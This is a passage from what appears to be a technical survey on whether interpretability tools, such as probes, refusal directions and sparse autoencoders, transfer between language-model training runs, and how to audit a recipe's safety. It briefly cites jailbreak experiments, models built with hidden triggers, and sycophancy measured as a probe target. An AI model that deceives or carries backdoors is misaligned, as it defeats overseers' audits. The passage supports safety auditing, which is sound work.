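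When the theorem applies, linear probes can recover the same information from both models' final activations. But the theorem covers only the last layer before the output. The matrix $A$ may also stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models can satisfy the theorem exactly and still have a low CKA or different nearest neighbours.

Roeder and colleagues also found evidence that real networks approach this kind of agreement. In small image models, linear similarity between runs increased during training and was higher for models with more hidden units or more training data. Across four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the last layers were more alike than earlier ones, but this didn't compare runs of the same model with different seeds.

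Separate runs never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs are not enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed pairs of models whose activations form the same clusters in a different arrangement. They then made the token vectors longer and longer without changing the activations. The last column is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set of activations into the other:

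| Length of token vectors | KL divergence between outputs | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Longer token vectors make both models more confident in the same answer. The KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so disagreement about unlikely tokens adds little to it. If a token has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other, it adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. But it changes the logarithm of the ratio, which the proof relies on, by 6.9. A small KL divergence, the measure Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare seeds, therefore doesn't prove that two runs share representations.

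Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in real image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity between their representations was only 0.55, so models with nearly the same loss can have different representations. The pair isn't an example of the theorem, because the divergence between the two models' outputs was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room to arrange ten categories. In a separate experiment with up to twenty seeds, wider networks had more similar representations.

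An auditor can get more information by comparing logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The 2025 paper proved that a related distance limits how different the representations can be, but the limit is informative only if the distance is below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.0001 for a model with $M = 4{,}096$ dimensions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a distance based directly on logits. In its experiments, models trained to copy another model preserved linearly readable concepts better when they matched its logits than when they matched its probabilities through the KL divergence. Comparing logits requires the scores of unlikely tokens too, so an outside auditor who receives only text can't do it.

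### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis and applied it to models with different architectures, training data and even kinds of input. To test it, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. If two photographs were close neighbours in the vision model, their captions were more likely to be close neighbours in a more capable language model than in a less capable one.

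The debate since then has mostly been about measurement. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared after they corrected for chance. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant, although the distances between neighbours did not match. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the whole geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also distinguishes relations from distances, but argues that the shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods. Its evidence comes from minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the smallest total distance.

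Koepke and colleagues raised a different objection in 2026. When they used many more images, the overlap between models' ten nearest neighbours collapsed, which suggested that models share only coarse structure.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strictness. Among 1,000 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, which makes the test much stricter. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly stable. About 88% of the connections that the spanning trees shared were links between nearest neighbours, so the trees add little evidence of wider agreement.

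They also questioned the correction for chance. For one family of language models, applying it to the best match over all layers changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its original sign. Whether the whole geometry converges is therefore an open question, but the evidence that larger models agree more on close neighbours has held up so far.

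None of this shows how closely two runs of the same recipe with different seeds agree. The Platonic hypothesis concerns what very different models have in common, and photographs of everyday scenes test little that matters for refusals. Runs of the same recipe should be more alike because they share data and architecture, but this doesn't guarantee that their representations have the same geometry.

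Shi and colleagues show why with a linear autoencoder, a model that compresses its input with an encoder and reconstructs it with a decoder. If $z$ is the compressed input and $D$ the decoder, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$Dz = (DA^{-1})(Az)$$

so the encoder can stretch its representation in any way the decoder can undo. The reconstruction error is the same in every case and can't determine the distances between inputs. Whether those distances agree between runs depends on the training procedure. The theory is exact only for simple models, and several of its predictions failed in trained networks that didn't satisfy its assumptions.

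### One task, two algorithms

Similar activations also don't show that two models compute with them in the same way. Olah and colleagues made the best-known case for the universality of circuits in 2020. As *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* quotes them, strong universality would let researchers compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies across models. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

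Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, is a useful test because researchers can describe the possible algorithms exactly. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on this and related mathematical operations. The networks used algorithms from one family, but networks from different runs learned different components from it.

Another 2023 study, *The Clock and the Pizza* by Zhong and colleagues, found two distinct algorithms for modular addition. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 4 is at 120° and 5 is at 150°. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

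$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The sum is 270°, which is the position of 9. The "pizza" algorithm instead averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

For 4 and 5, the midpoint lies at 135°. For 10 and 11, which also add up to 9 on the clock, it lies at 315°, on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on the same line, so the network only has to identify the line. The method fails for 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network needs a second circle with different spacing for such pairs.

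Either algorithm can solve the task, and which one a network learns can depend on its settings or starting weights. An auditor who compared only how the two networks represent the input numbers would find the same circle in both. To tell the algorithms apart, the auditor has to examine the later steps or intervene on them.

### Neurons and attention heads

Findings about individual neurons transfer poorly between language models. Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2024 that in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, only a small share of neurons had counterparts in the other models that responded to the same inputs.

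Attention heads are more consistent in what they do, but not in where they are or how many share a job. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of a small model with two layers of eight heads. In every run some heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and others were induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. The first number in each pair is the layer and the second is the head:

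| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Seeds 1 and 4 each have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 have one of each. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, but renumbering them can't account for this difference. If an auditor disabled the single induction head in seed 2 and then only its closest match in seed 1, seed 1 would still have a working induction head.

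To compare how the runs developed, Wang and colleagues measured how each head affects the prediction of each token. They made small random changes to a head's weights and checked whether changes that made the model worse overall made it especially bad at predicting that token. They plotted the results for 260,000 tokens in two dimensions. The plots for all four seeds had a similar long shape, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Each plot also had a fin-shaped group of tokens that follow a series of spaces, but this group broke away from the main body during training in only two seeds.

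This similarity is impressive but hard to quantify, because the researchers compared the plots by eye and examined only the first seed closely. In that seed, one direction explained 95% of the variation, and it mainly reflected the average effect of all the heads on each token. Runs could therefore produce similar shapes because their averages match, even if the individual heads contribute quite differently.

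In larger sets of seeds, attention heads also vary less in when they develop than in where. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, searched nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model for heads that help it interpret ambiguous words, such as a head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In every seed, attention to the helpful word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. The head with the strongest attention to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Unlike the order of heads within a layer, this difference is not arbitrary, because layer 4 can use the output of layer 3.

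*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports the same pattern for previous-token heads, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged around step 1,000 in every run. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations make the agreement look more precise than it is, because any two curves that stay flat, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The study also measured only where the heads attend, and didn't disable any to test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

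In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model with six random seeds on simple stories, some of which required it to recall a code word from earlier in the text. All six runs learned to do this. In one run, the method for finding important attention heads picked out four heads in the first of the eight layers. Disabling them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling four other heads in that layer had almost no effect. In the other five runs, the method picked out heads in the last three layers.

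Xu then tested whether the circuit from the first run matters in a second one. Disabling the second run's own important heads cut its accuracy from 53% to 27%, and disabling the heads in the same positions as the first run's circuit cut it to 25%. Xu concludes that both runs use those first-layer heads. However, head numbers are arbitrary, and the control for this test disabled heads in the last two layers, so disabling any four first-layer heads in the second run might have done similar damage. Either way, the method had failed to identify first-layer heads that the second run needed, so an auditor shouldn't treat the heads it identifies as the complete circuit.

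Xu also suggests that the second run's more widely spread circuit helped it on harder versions of the task, where it reached 66% accuracy and the first run reached 33%. But the first run had scored 94% on those versions at one checkpoint and 22% at a later one, so the gap between the runs could easily depend on when Xu measured them.

Failed training runs can distort these comparisons. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the same GPT-2-based recipe but different seeds, and three ended with clearly worse predictions than the others. One of Oskin's interpretability measures scores how well a unit's weights indicate which inputs activate it. The three failed models scored between 41 and 49 and the other five between 34 and 38, so the failed models looked easier to understand. An auditor should compare the loss of two runs before interpreting differences in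 their circuits.

### Which descriptions carry over

Among the properties tested across seeds, the kinds of components a model develops and roughly when they appear in training are the most repeatable. The layer where a component appears is less consistent, and the number of attention heads that perform the same function can change. A finding about a particular neuron or head is unlikely to hold for another run unless someone first finds its counterpart.

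Because a component's location can differ between runs, auditors can record a test for each component along with its location. "Head 1:6 performs induction" doesn't help them find the induction head in the next run. If the record also describes the inputs used, the attention pattern that identified the head and the effect of disabling it, someone can repeat the search. Searching by attention pattern can take little compute. All 36 models in the study of previous-token heads were run on a laptop. Auditors still need to disable the heads again, because a head with the right attention pattern may contribute little to the answer.

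The evidence for this advice comes from small models and from functions that help predict almost any text. Training strongly pushes every run to develop a previous-token head, but it puts much less pressure on how a model recognises an unusual dangerous request. Finding similar basic heads across runs is therefore weak evidence that refusal circuits will also repeat. Among the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, runs whose refusal directions matched after a rotation still failed on different jailbreaks.

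## Moving probes, directions and feature dictionaries from one run to another

Because separate runs use different coordinates, a probe built for one usually fails on another. If the two models' activations have the same geometry, though, an auditor can rotate the probe to fit the second model instead of building a new one. Researchers have also tried to transfer sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which are directions they add to a model's activations to change its output.

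Directions for broad properties of a prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, have transferred well from one run to another, but individual sparse autoencoder features have transferred much less well. Training a second sparse autoencoder on the same model also gives partly different features, so an auditor has to separate differences between the autoencoders from differences between the models.

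### Fitting a rotation

Let $a_i$ be the first model's activation on input $i$ and $b_i$ the second model's, after subtracting each model's average activation. The Procrustes rotation $R$ brings the two sets as close together as possible:

$$R = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\ \sum_i \lVert Q a_i - b_i\rVert^2$$

The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ allows rotations and mirror images but no stretching. The problem has an exact solution. We sum the matrices $b_i a_i^\top$ over all inputs, then factor the sum into $U\Sigma V^\top$ with a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. Dropping the stretch $\Sigma$ gives the solution, $R = UV^\top$.

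Suppose two models have only two activations each, and an auditor runs both on three inputs:

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

In two dimensions a rotation is a single angle $\varphi$. Writing $a_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and $b_i = (x'_i, y'_i)$, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\sum_i (x_i y'_i - y_i x'_i)}{\sum_i (x_i x'_i + y_i y'_i)}$$

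The top sum is 10 and the bottom sum is 0, so $\varphi$ is 90°. A probe that reads the first coordinate, $w = (1, 0)$, gives the three inputs scores of 2, 0 and −2 on run 1. The same probe gives 0, −1 and 1 on run 2, so the input that had the lowest score now has the highest. The rotated probe $Rw = (0, 1)$ gives 2, 0 and −2 on run 2, matching the original scores.

The procedure for a language model is the same, with thousands of dimensions and some checks:

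1. Run both models on the same texts and record their activations at the same layer and token positions. The texts should resemble those the tool will read.
2. Subtract each model's average activation and fit $R$.
3. Multiply a probe or steering vector by $R$. For a sparse autoencoder, rotate the second model's activations back with $R^\top$ and leave the autoencoder as it is.
4. Test the tool on inputs that played no part in the fit. Compare it with the unrotated tool and with one built for the second model.
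5. Fit another rotation on mismatched inputs, pairing the first model's activation on one text with the second model's activation on a different text, and repeat the test.

The mismatched fit is necessary because a rotation is very flexible. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million free parameters, enough to line up the overall shapes of two clouds of points even if the individual points don't correspond. If the tool works as well after the mismatched fit, its success isn't evidence that the two models represent the same inputs in the same way.

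Two runs can differ by more than a rotation, since later layers can undo any invertible matrix $M$ applied to one layer's activations $h$. A steering vector $v$ transforms as the activations do and becomes $Mv$, but a probe $w$ has to become $M^{-\top}w$ to keep its scores, because $(M^{-\top}w)\cdot(Mh) = w\cdot h$. When $M$ is a rotation, $M^{-\top} = M$, so the same matrix can move both steering vectors and probes.

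Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how much restricting the map to a rotation weakens steering. For each word, they calculated the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They used 6,000 words to fit maps from one language model to another from a different family, then tried to steer the second model towards 300 other words. A rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map.

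More flexible maps can transfer probes less accurately than a rotation does. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. Ridge regression and small neural networks predicted the second model's activations on new sentences better than a rotation did, but probes moved with them were less accurate. Ridge regression shrank the directions along which activations varied least in the fitting text about seven times as much as those along which they varied most, and the probes partly relied on the low-variance directions.

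### Moving a feature dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature and adds them up to rebuild the activation. Researchers often compare two autoencoders by pairing each decoder direction in one with the most similar direction in the other. A stricter test is to apply the first model's autoencoder to the second model and measure the explained variance,

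$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is an activation, $\hat h_i$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann compared nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds. In the middle layers, their feature dictionaries were nearly the same by cosine similarity: at least 99% of features had a match above 0.5 in the other model's autoencoder, and the average best match was above 0.9. But when McCann applied one seed's autoencoder to the other seeds' activations, the average explained variance was always negative from the third of the six layers onwards. It fell as low as −2.11, a squared error about three times that of the constant prediction. One rotation for each pair of models and each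 layer raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations themselves look random. The distance of a rotation in $d$ dimensions from no rotation at all is

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$$

and a random rotation has a trace near zero, which gives $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32.00 for these models. The measured average was 31.99.

The high decoder similarity is therefore hard to explain. If one model's coordinates are a random rotation of another's, features with the same meaning should point in unrelated directions. The best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.16. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia-70m model, and afterwards no pair of features reached a cosine of 0.7. McCann's dictionaries may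 have started from the same random values and kept some resemblance to them, but that is a guess. Whatever the cause, the matched decoder directions did not show that a dictionary would work on the other model.

The recovery of explained variance is also weaker evidence than it looks. As a control, McCann took a toy transformer that checks nested brackets and fed its autoencoder random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations. The autoencoder reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, only slightly below the 0.976 to 0.990 for real activations from other seeds after rotation. Much of the recovery could therefore come from matching the average and covariance of the activations, whether or not the features mean the same thing in both models.

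A better test of the features is whether each one is active on the same words in both models. Before rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two Pythia seeds was below 0.08 at every layer. After rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. McCann used the same autoencoder for both models, so the mismatch must come from the models or an imperfect rotation rather than from differences between autoencoders. An auditor who labelled a feature "requests about weapons" in one run would have to recheck the label before using it in another.

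Predictions about individual components failed too. In the toy transformer, McCann measured how much replacing each of ten components with its average output raised the loss. Even after a search for the best alignment of the weights, these effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds, compared with a target of 0.99 set beforehand. Three of the four pairs of models nevertheless had almost identical outputs.

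### Moving a refusal direction

The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues includes the most relevant test for a safety audit. It used twelve models from three pretraining runs on the same data. In each model, the researchers found the direction in the activations that best controls whether it refuses a request. Directions from different pretraining runs were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.03. They then measured how much influence a direction borrowed from another model had on refusal, counting the influence of the model's own direction as 1:

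| Borrowed direction | Average effect | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Another pretraining run, unrotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| Another pretraining run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| Another pretraining run, rotation fitted on mismatched inputs | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |
| Same pretraining run, unrotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |

The researchers decided in advance that the rotated direction had to have at least half the effect of the model's own direction and clearly beat the mismatched fit. It did so in eleven of the twelve models. When they fitted the rotation on standardised activations, eleven models passed again, but a different one failed. A single model's failure may therefore be due more to the fit than to the model.

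About half of the activations used for the fit came from the chat template, the fixed markers around every user's message. Because these markers are the same in every prompt, two models are easy to align at those positions. Without these activations, the cosine similarity between the rotated direction and the target model's own direction fell from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30 in the models from one pretraining run. For that run, the transfer probably depended more on the template than on how the models represent requests.

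A closer match to the target's own direction did not mean a larger effect. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 had effects of 0.90 to 1.20, while in three others, directions above 0.9 had effects of only 0.59 to 0.79. A partly correct direction may have nearly the maximum effect, which would explain the first group but not the second. Chang and colleagues conclude that the direction is "transportable by a rotation, but not shown to be the target's own".

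An auditor could use a result like this to argue that two runs control refusal in a broadly similar way, but not to assume that the prompts that get past refusal in one run will also work on the other.

### Moving a probe

Alpman and Altun moved probes between model families, which is a harder test than moving them between seeds of one recipe because the models also differed in architecture and training data. They fitted each rotation on 600 unlabelled sentences. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On three tasks whose answer depends only on the prompt, including recognising unsafe requests, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. On a test of whether statements are true, they kept 86%.

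The simplest probes, whose direction is the difference between the average activations of each class, transferred best. Logistic regression can achieve higher accuracy on the original model by using directions in which activations vary little, but those directions correspond poorly between models. On unsafe requests, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.97 after transfer, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression.

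Results were worse for sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to agree with the user. The simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and that of logistic regression from 0.82 to 0.62. This is partly because models give in on different questions, so even a perfectly moved probe would predict the behaviour of the model it was trained on instead of the new one. On one subset of prompts, this difference between models accounted for 98% of the simple probe's drop. Over all prompts it accounted for 31%, and the rest came from moving the direction imperfectly. A probe for a property of the prompt is therefore safer to move between runs than one for the model's own behaviour.

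Moving a probe also saves less work than it seems to. Alpman and Altun found that, for recognising unsafe requests, a moved probe was only as good as a new one trained on at most four labelled examples. For their mathematics task, it was as good as a new one trained on 57. They recommend retraining when the original labelled texts are still available. But only a moved probe tests whether the direction found in the first run still works, because a retrained probe will use any direction that separates the examples. An auditor who wants to know whether two runs represent a property in the same way should test both probes and compare them.

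The threshold at which a probe raises an alarm has to be chosen separately. When the researchers set it on unrelated harmless prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms, the moved probe flagged 31% of safe prompts that contained alarming words, and a probe trained on the target model flagged 27%. When they set it on safe prompts like these instead, the moved probe caught 81% of unsafe requests and the target's own probe caught 86%.

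If two models descend from the same pretraining run, a probe trained on one may work on the other without being rotated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test. A turn of 30° leaves $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the distance between the two groups along the old direction, which is usually enough to separate them.

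Tsatsos also cites two earlier experiments in which transfer sometimes failed. Kissane and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model to its chat version, and it worked almost as well as a newly trained one for Mistral-7B but poorly for a small Gemma model. MacDiarmid and colleagues built models with hidden triggers and found that a direction for detecting the trigger carried over between models with the same base, but not between models with different bases. Coordinates can also change a lot within one pretraining run. The explained variance of an unrotated autoencoder fell to −0.86 between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, and a rotation raised it only to 0.73.

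An auditor can first try the old probe unchanged if only the fine-tuning was repeated, but will almost certainly need to rotate it after a new pretraining run.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

An auditor could avoid moving a dictionary by training a new one on each run and comparing their features, but the features also depend on the random seed used to train each dictionary. According to Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same Llama model from different starting weights shared only about 30% of their features.

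Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They kept the data and its order the same and changed only the autoencoder's starting weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. That share averaged about 75%. Around half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the autoencoders, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The 30% for Llama isn't directly comparable, because the model and the dictionaries were different.

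With figures like these, about a quarter of one dictionary's features would be missing from another even if the two models were identical. To allow for this, an auditor can train two dictionaries on each model and measure how much they vary when the model stays the same. Only a clearly worse match between dictionaries from different models, after rotation, is evidence that the models differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to reappear, taken together, occupy much the same part of activation space in every dictionary, so they are not simply noise. Each dictionary divides that space differently. To show how this can happen, the researchers made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only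 about 25%. Many sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set training finds.

An auditor may therefore be able to reuse a finding about a group of related features in another run, even when a finding about one of those features wouldn't hold there. In GPT-2, the unstable features were individually less important. Removing a random set of them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable features more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

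A feature can have a plausible description and still fail to reappear in another training run. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatic tools still found convincing descriptions for many features. Few of those features reappeared in autoencoders trained with a different seed.

Even matching features may not have the same effect on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, then separately removed the matching feature found by another autoencoder, and compared how the output changed. The two changes were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and for none of the pairs when Li shuffled the matches.

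Li's formula for the difference between what two matched features add at their own layer shows why similar directions aren't enough:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the features' activity agrees across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. A score of 0 means the two features add exactly the same thing, and Li predicted that pairs scoring 0.25 or less would have the same effect on the output. With equal strengths and $c = 0.95$, a pair with $\rho = 0.95$ scores about 0.2 and passes. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the score is 1.05, which is worse than removing the feature. The prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the main test, so an auditor could use it to screen matches before running the test on the output, which takes more computation. Li tested only image models, though.

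### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Longer training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens. The type of autoencoder matters more. These are some of the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for the same layer and dictionary size:

| Type | Features active at once | Explained variance | Almost never reappear | Almost always reappear |
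|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. They reconstruct activations well, but the features they learn depend more on the random seed than those of the older ReLU autoencoders. This is true even when both types explain a similar share of the variance, though the ReLU type then uses almost three times as many features at once, which makes each activation harder to interpret.

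Pooling offers a way around the trade-off. The researchers combined the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. This method requires training the autoencoder several times, but that still takes far less compute than another pretraining run. However, the final training made some features less repeatable, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

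Pooling could also discard features that matter for a safety audit. Unstable features are active less often, and a feature for an unusual dangerous request would also be rarely active, so it could be dropped along with everything else that doesn't reappear. The experiments didn't look for safety-related features, so they don't show how often this would happen. An auditor could keep the unstable features in a separate list and check any that respond to sensitive prompts.

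Researchers can also predict feature stability without training more autoencoders. Lim and colleagues did so on Pythia-70m with an AUROC of 0.869, using six simple statistics from a single dictionary. A feature's activation frequency alone gave only 0.610. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its nearest neighbours, and features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. The method worked almost as well on larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

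Gerasimov and colleagues list other remedies, including tying features to typical examples in the data, training on text that the model wrote, and imposing an order on the features. All of these aim to make the tool repeatable, but none makes two language models more alike.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about dictionaries in general. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that if activations consist of a fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 also appeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. This is compatible with the instability other researchers found, because the theory predicts agreement on common features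 but not on rare ones in a small dictionary. If the theory is right, an auditor looking for a rare feature would need a very large dictionary or training text in which the feature is common.

### Whether runs need to share coordinates

For many purposes, a developer gains little by making runs use the same coordinates, because a few hundred sentences are enough to fit a rotation between them, and the rotated probe takes no more compute to run than the original. The auditor needs activations from the first model to fit the rotation, so someone has to keep either that model's checkpoint or a file of its activations on the fitting texts. For 600 sentences, with one activation of 4,096 numbers each, that file is only about 10 megabytes. The runs' representations still need to converge to a shared geometry, because a rotation can't create one.

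A good overall fit can hide an error in the direction an auditor cares about. Suppose a concept accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations, and the fitted rotation reverses its direction. The error is then twice the size of the concept's component, so the squared error is four times the concept's variance, or 0.4% of the total. The fit could still explain 99.6% of the variance, but the moved probe would give the opposite answer every time. This is most likely when the fitting texts hardly involve the concept, because the data then don't determine which way its direction should point. Alpman and Altun found that directions with little variance aligned worse than others in every pair of models they tested.

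Using more varied texts for fitting helps. When the researchers replaced 600 encyclopedia-style sentences with 600 from a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, the AUROC of a probe for malicious instructions rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on an unfamiliar dataset.

An auditor also can't rely on a tool from the first run to find something that only the second run has learned. If the second model picked up a new shortcut or a hidden trigger, the old dictionary would have no feature for it. High explained variance wouldn't rule this out, since McCann's autoencoder could reconstruct random noise. To look for new behaviour, the auditor has to train a new dictionary on the second run or test the model directly, even if the two runs share coordinates.

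## How many runs to test, and how to record which one was tested

Few developers will repeat a large pretraining run just for an audit, so an auditor will often have only one run to test. The auditor can clear a single checkpoint without testing other runs, but has to know how much runs of the same training recipe differ before saying how safe the recipe usually is or clearing an untested model trained with it.

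### What one run can't show

A measured property $Y$, such as the share of jailbreaks that work, breaks down as the scores of the MultiBERTs models did, into a recipe average $\mu$, an effect $a_i$ of pretraining run $i$ and an effect $b_{ij}$ of its $j$th post-training. Adding the noise $e_{ijt}$ in test $t$ gives

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Repeating the test shows how large $e$ is, and repeating the post-training shows how large $b$ is. But $a_i$ is the same in every measurement of every model from run $i$, so repeating either one on a single run can't separate $a_i$ from $\mu$. Suppose three models post-trained from one run fail on 24%, 25% and 26% of the prompts. Runs of this recipe may average 25%, or they may average 35% and this run may be unusually good.

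Asking one model more questions wouldn't help an auditor estimate its recipe's average failure rate. Each model in the jailbreak experiment gave about 64,000 answers, so chance in sampling them adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the standard deviation of the model's average failure rate. An auditor who allowed only for that noise would report a margin of ±0.4 points. But Chang and colleagues found a typical gap of 3.44 points between one model and its recipe's average, which makes the margin ±6.7 points.

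Their split of the variance (49% for the data recipe, 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed) is uncertain, with 95% intervals of 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the seed. Within one recipe, it corresponds to standard deviations of roughly $\sigma_a = 2.7$ points between pretraining runs and $\sigma_b = 2.1$ points between safety trainings of the same run. If a developer trains $k$ runs and post-trains each one $m$ times, the standard error of the overall average is

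$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{km}}$$

Pretraining one of these models took about 745 GPU-hours, and safety training and testing took about 32, which gives these approximate errors and costs:

| Pretraining runs | Safety trainings of each | Standard error (points) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 780 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 870 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2,330 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 2,620 |
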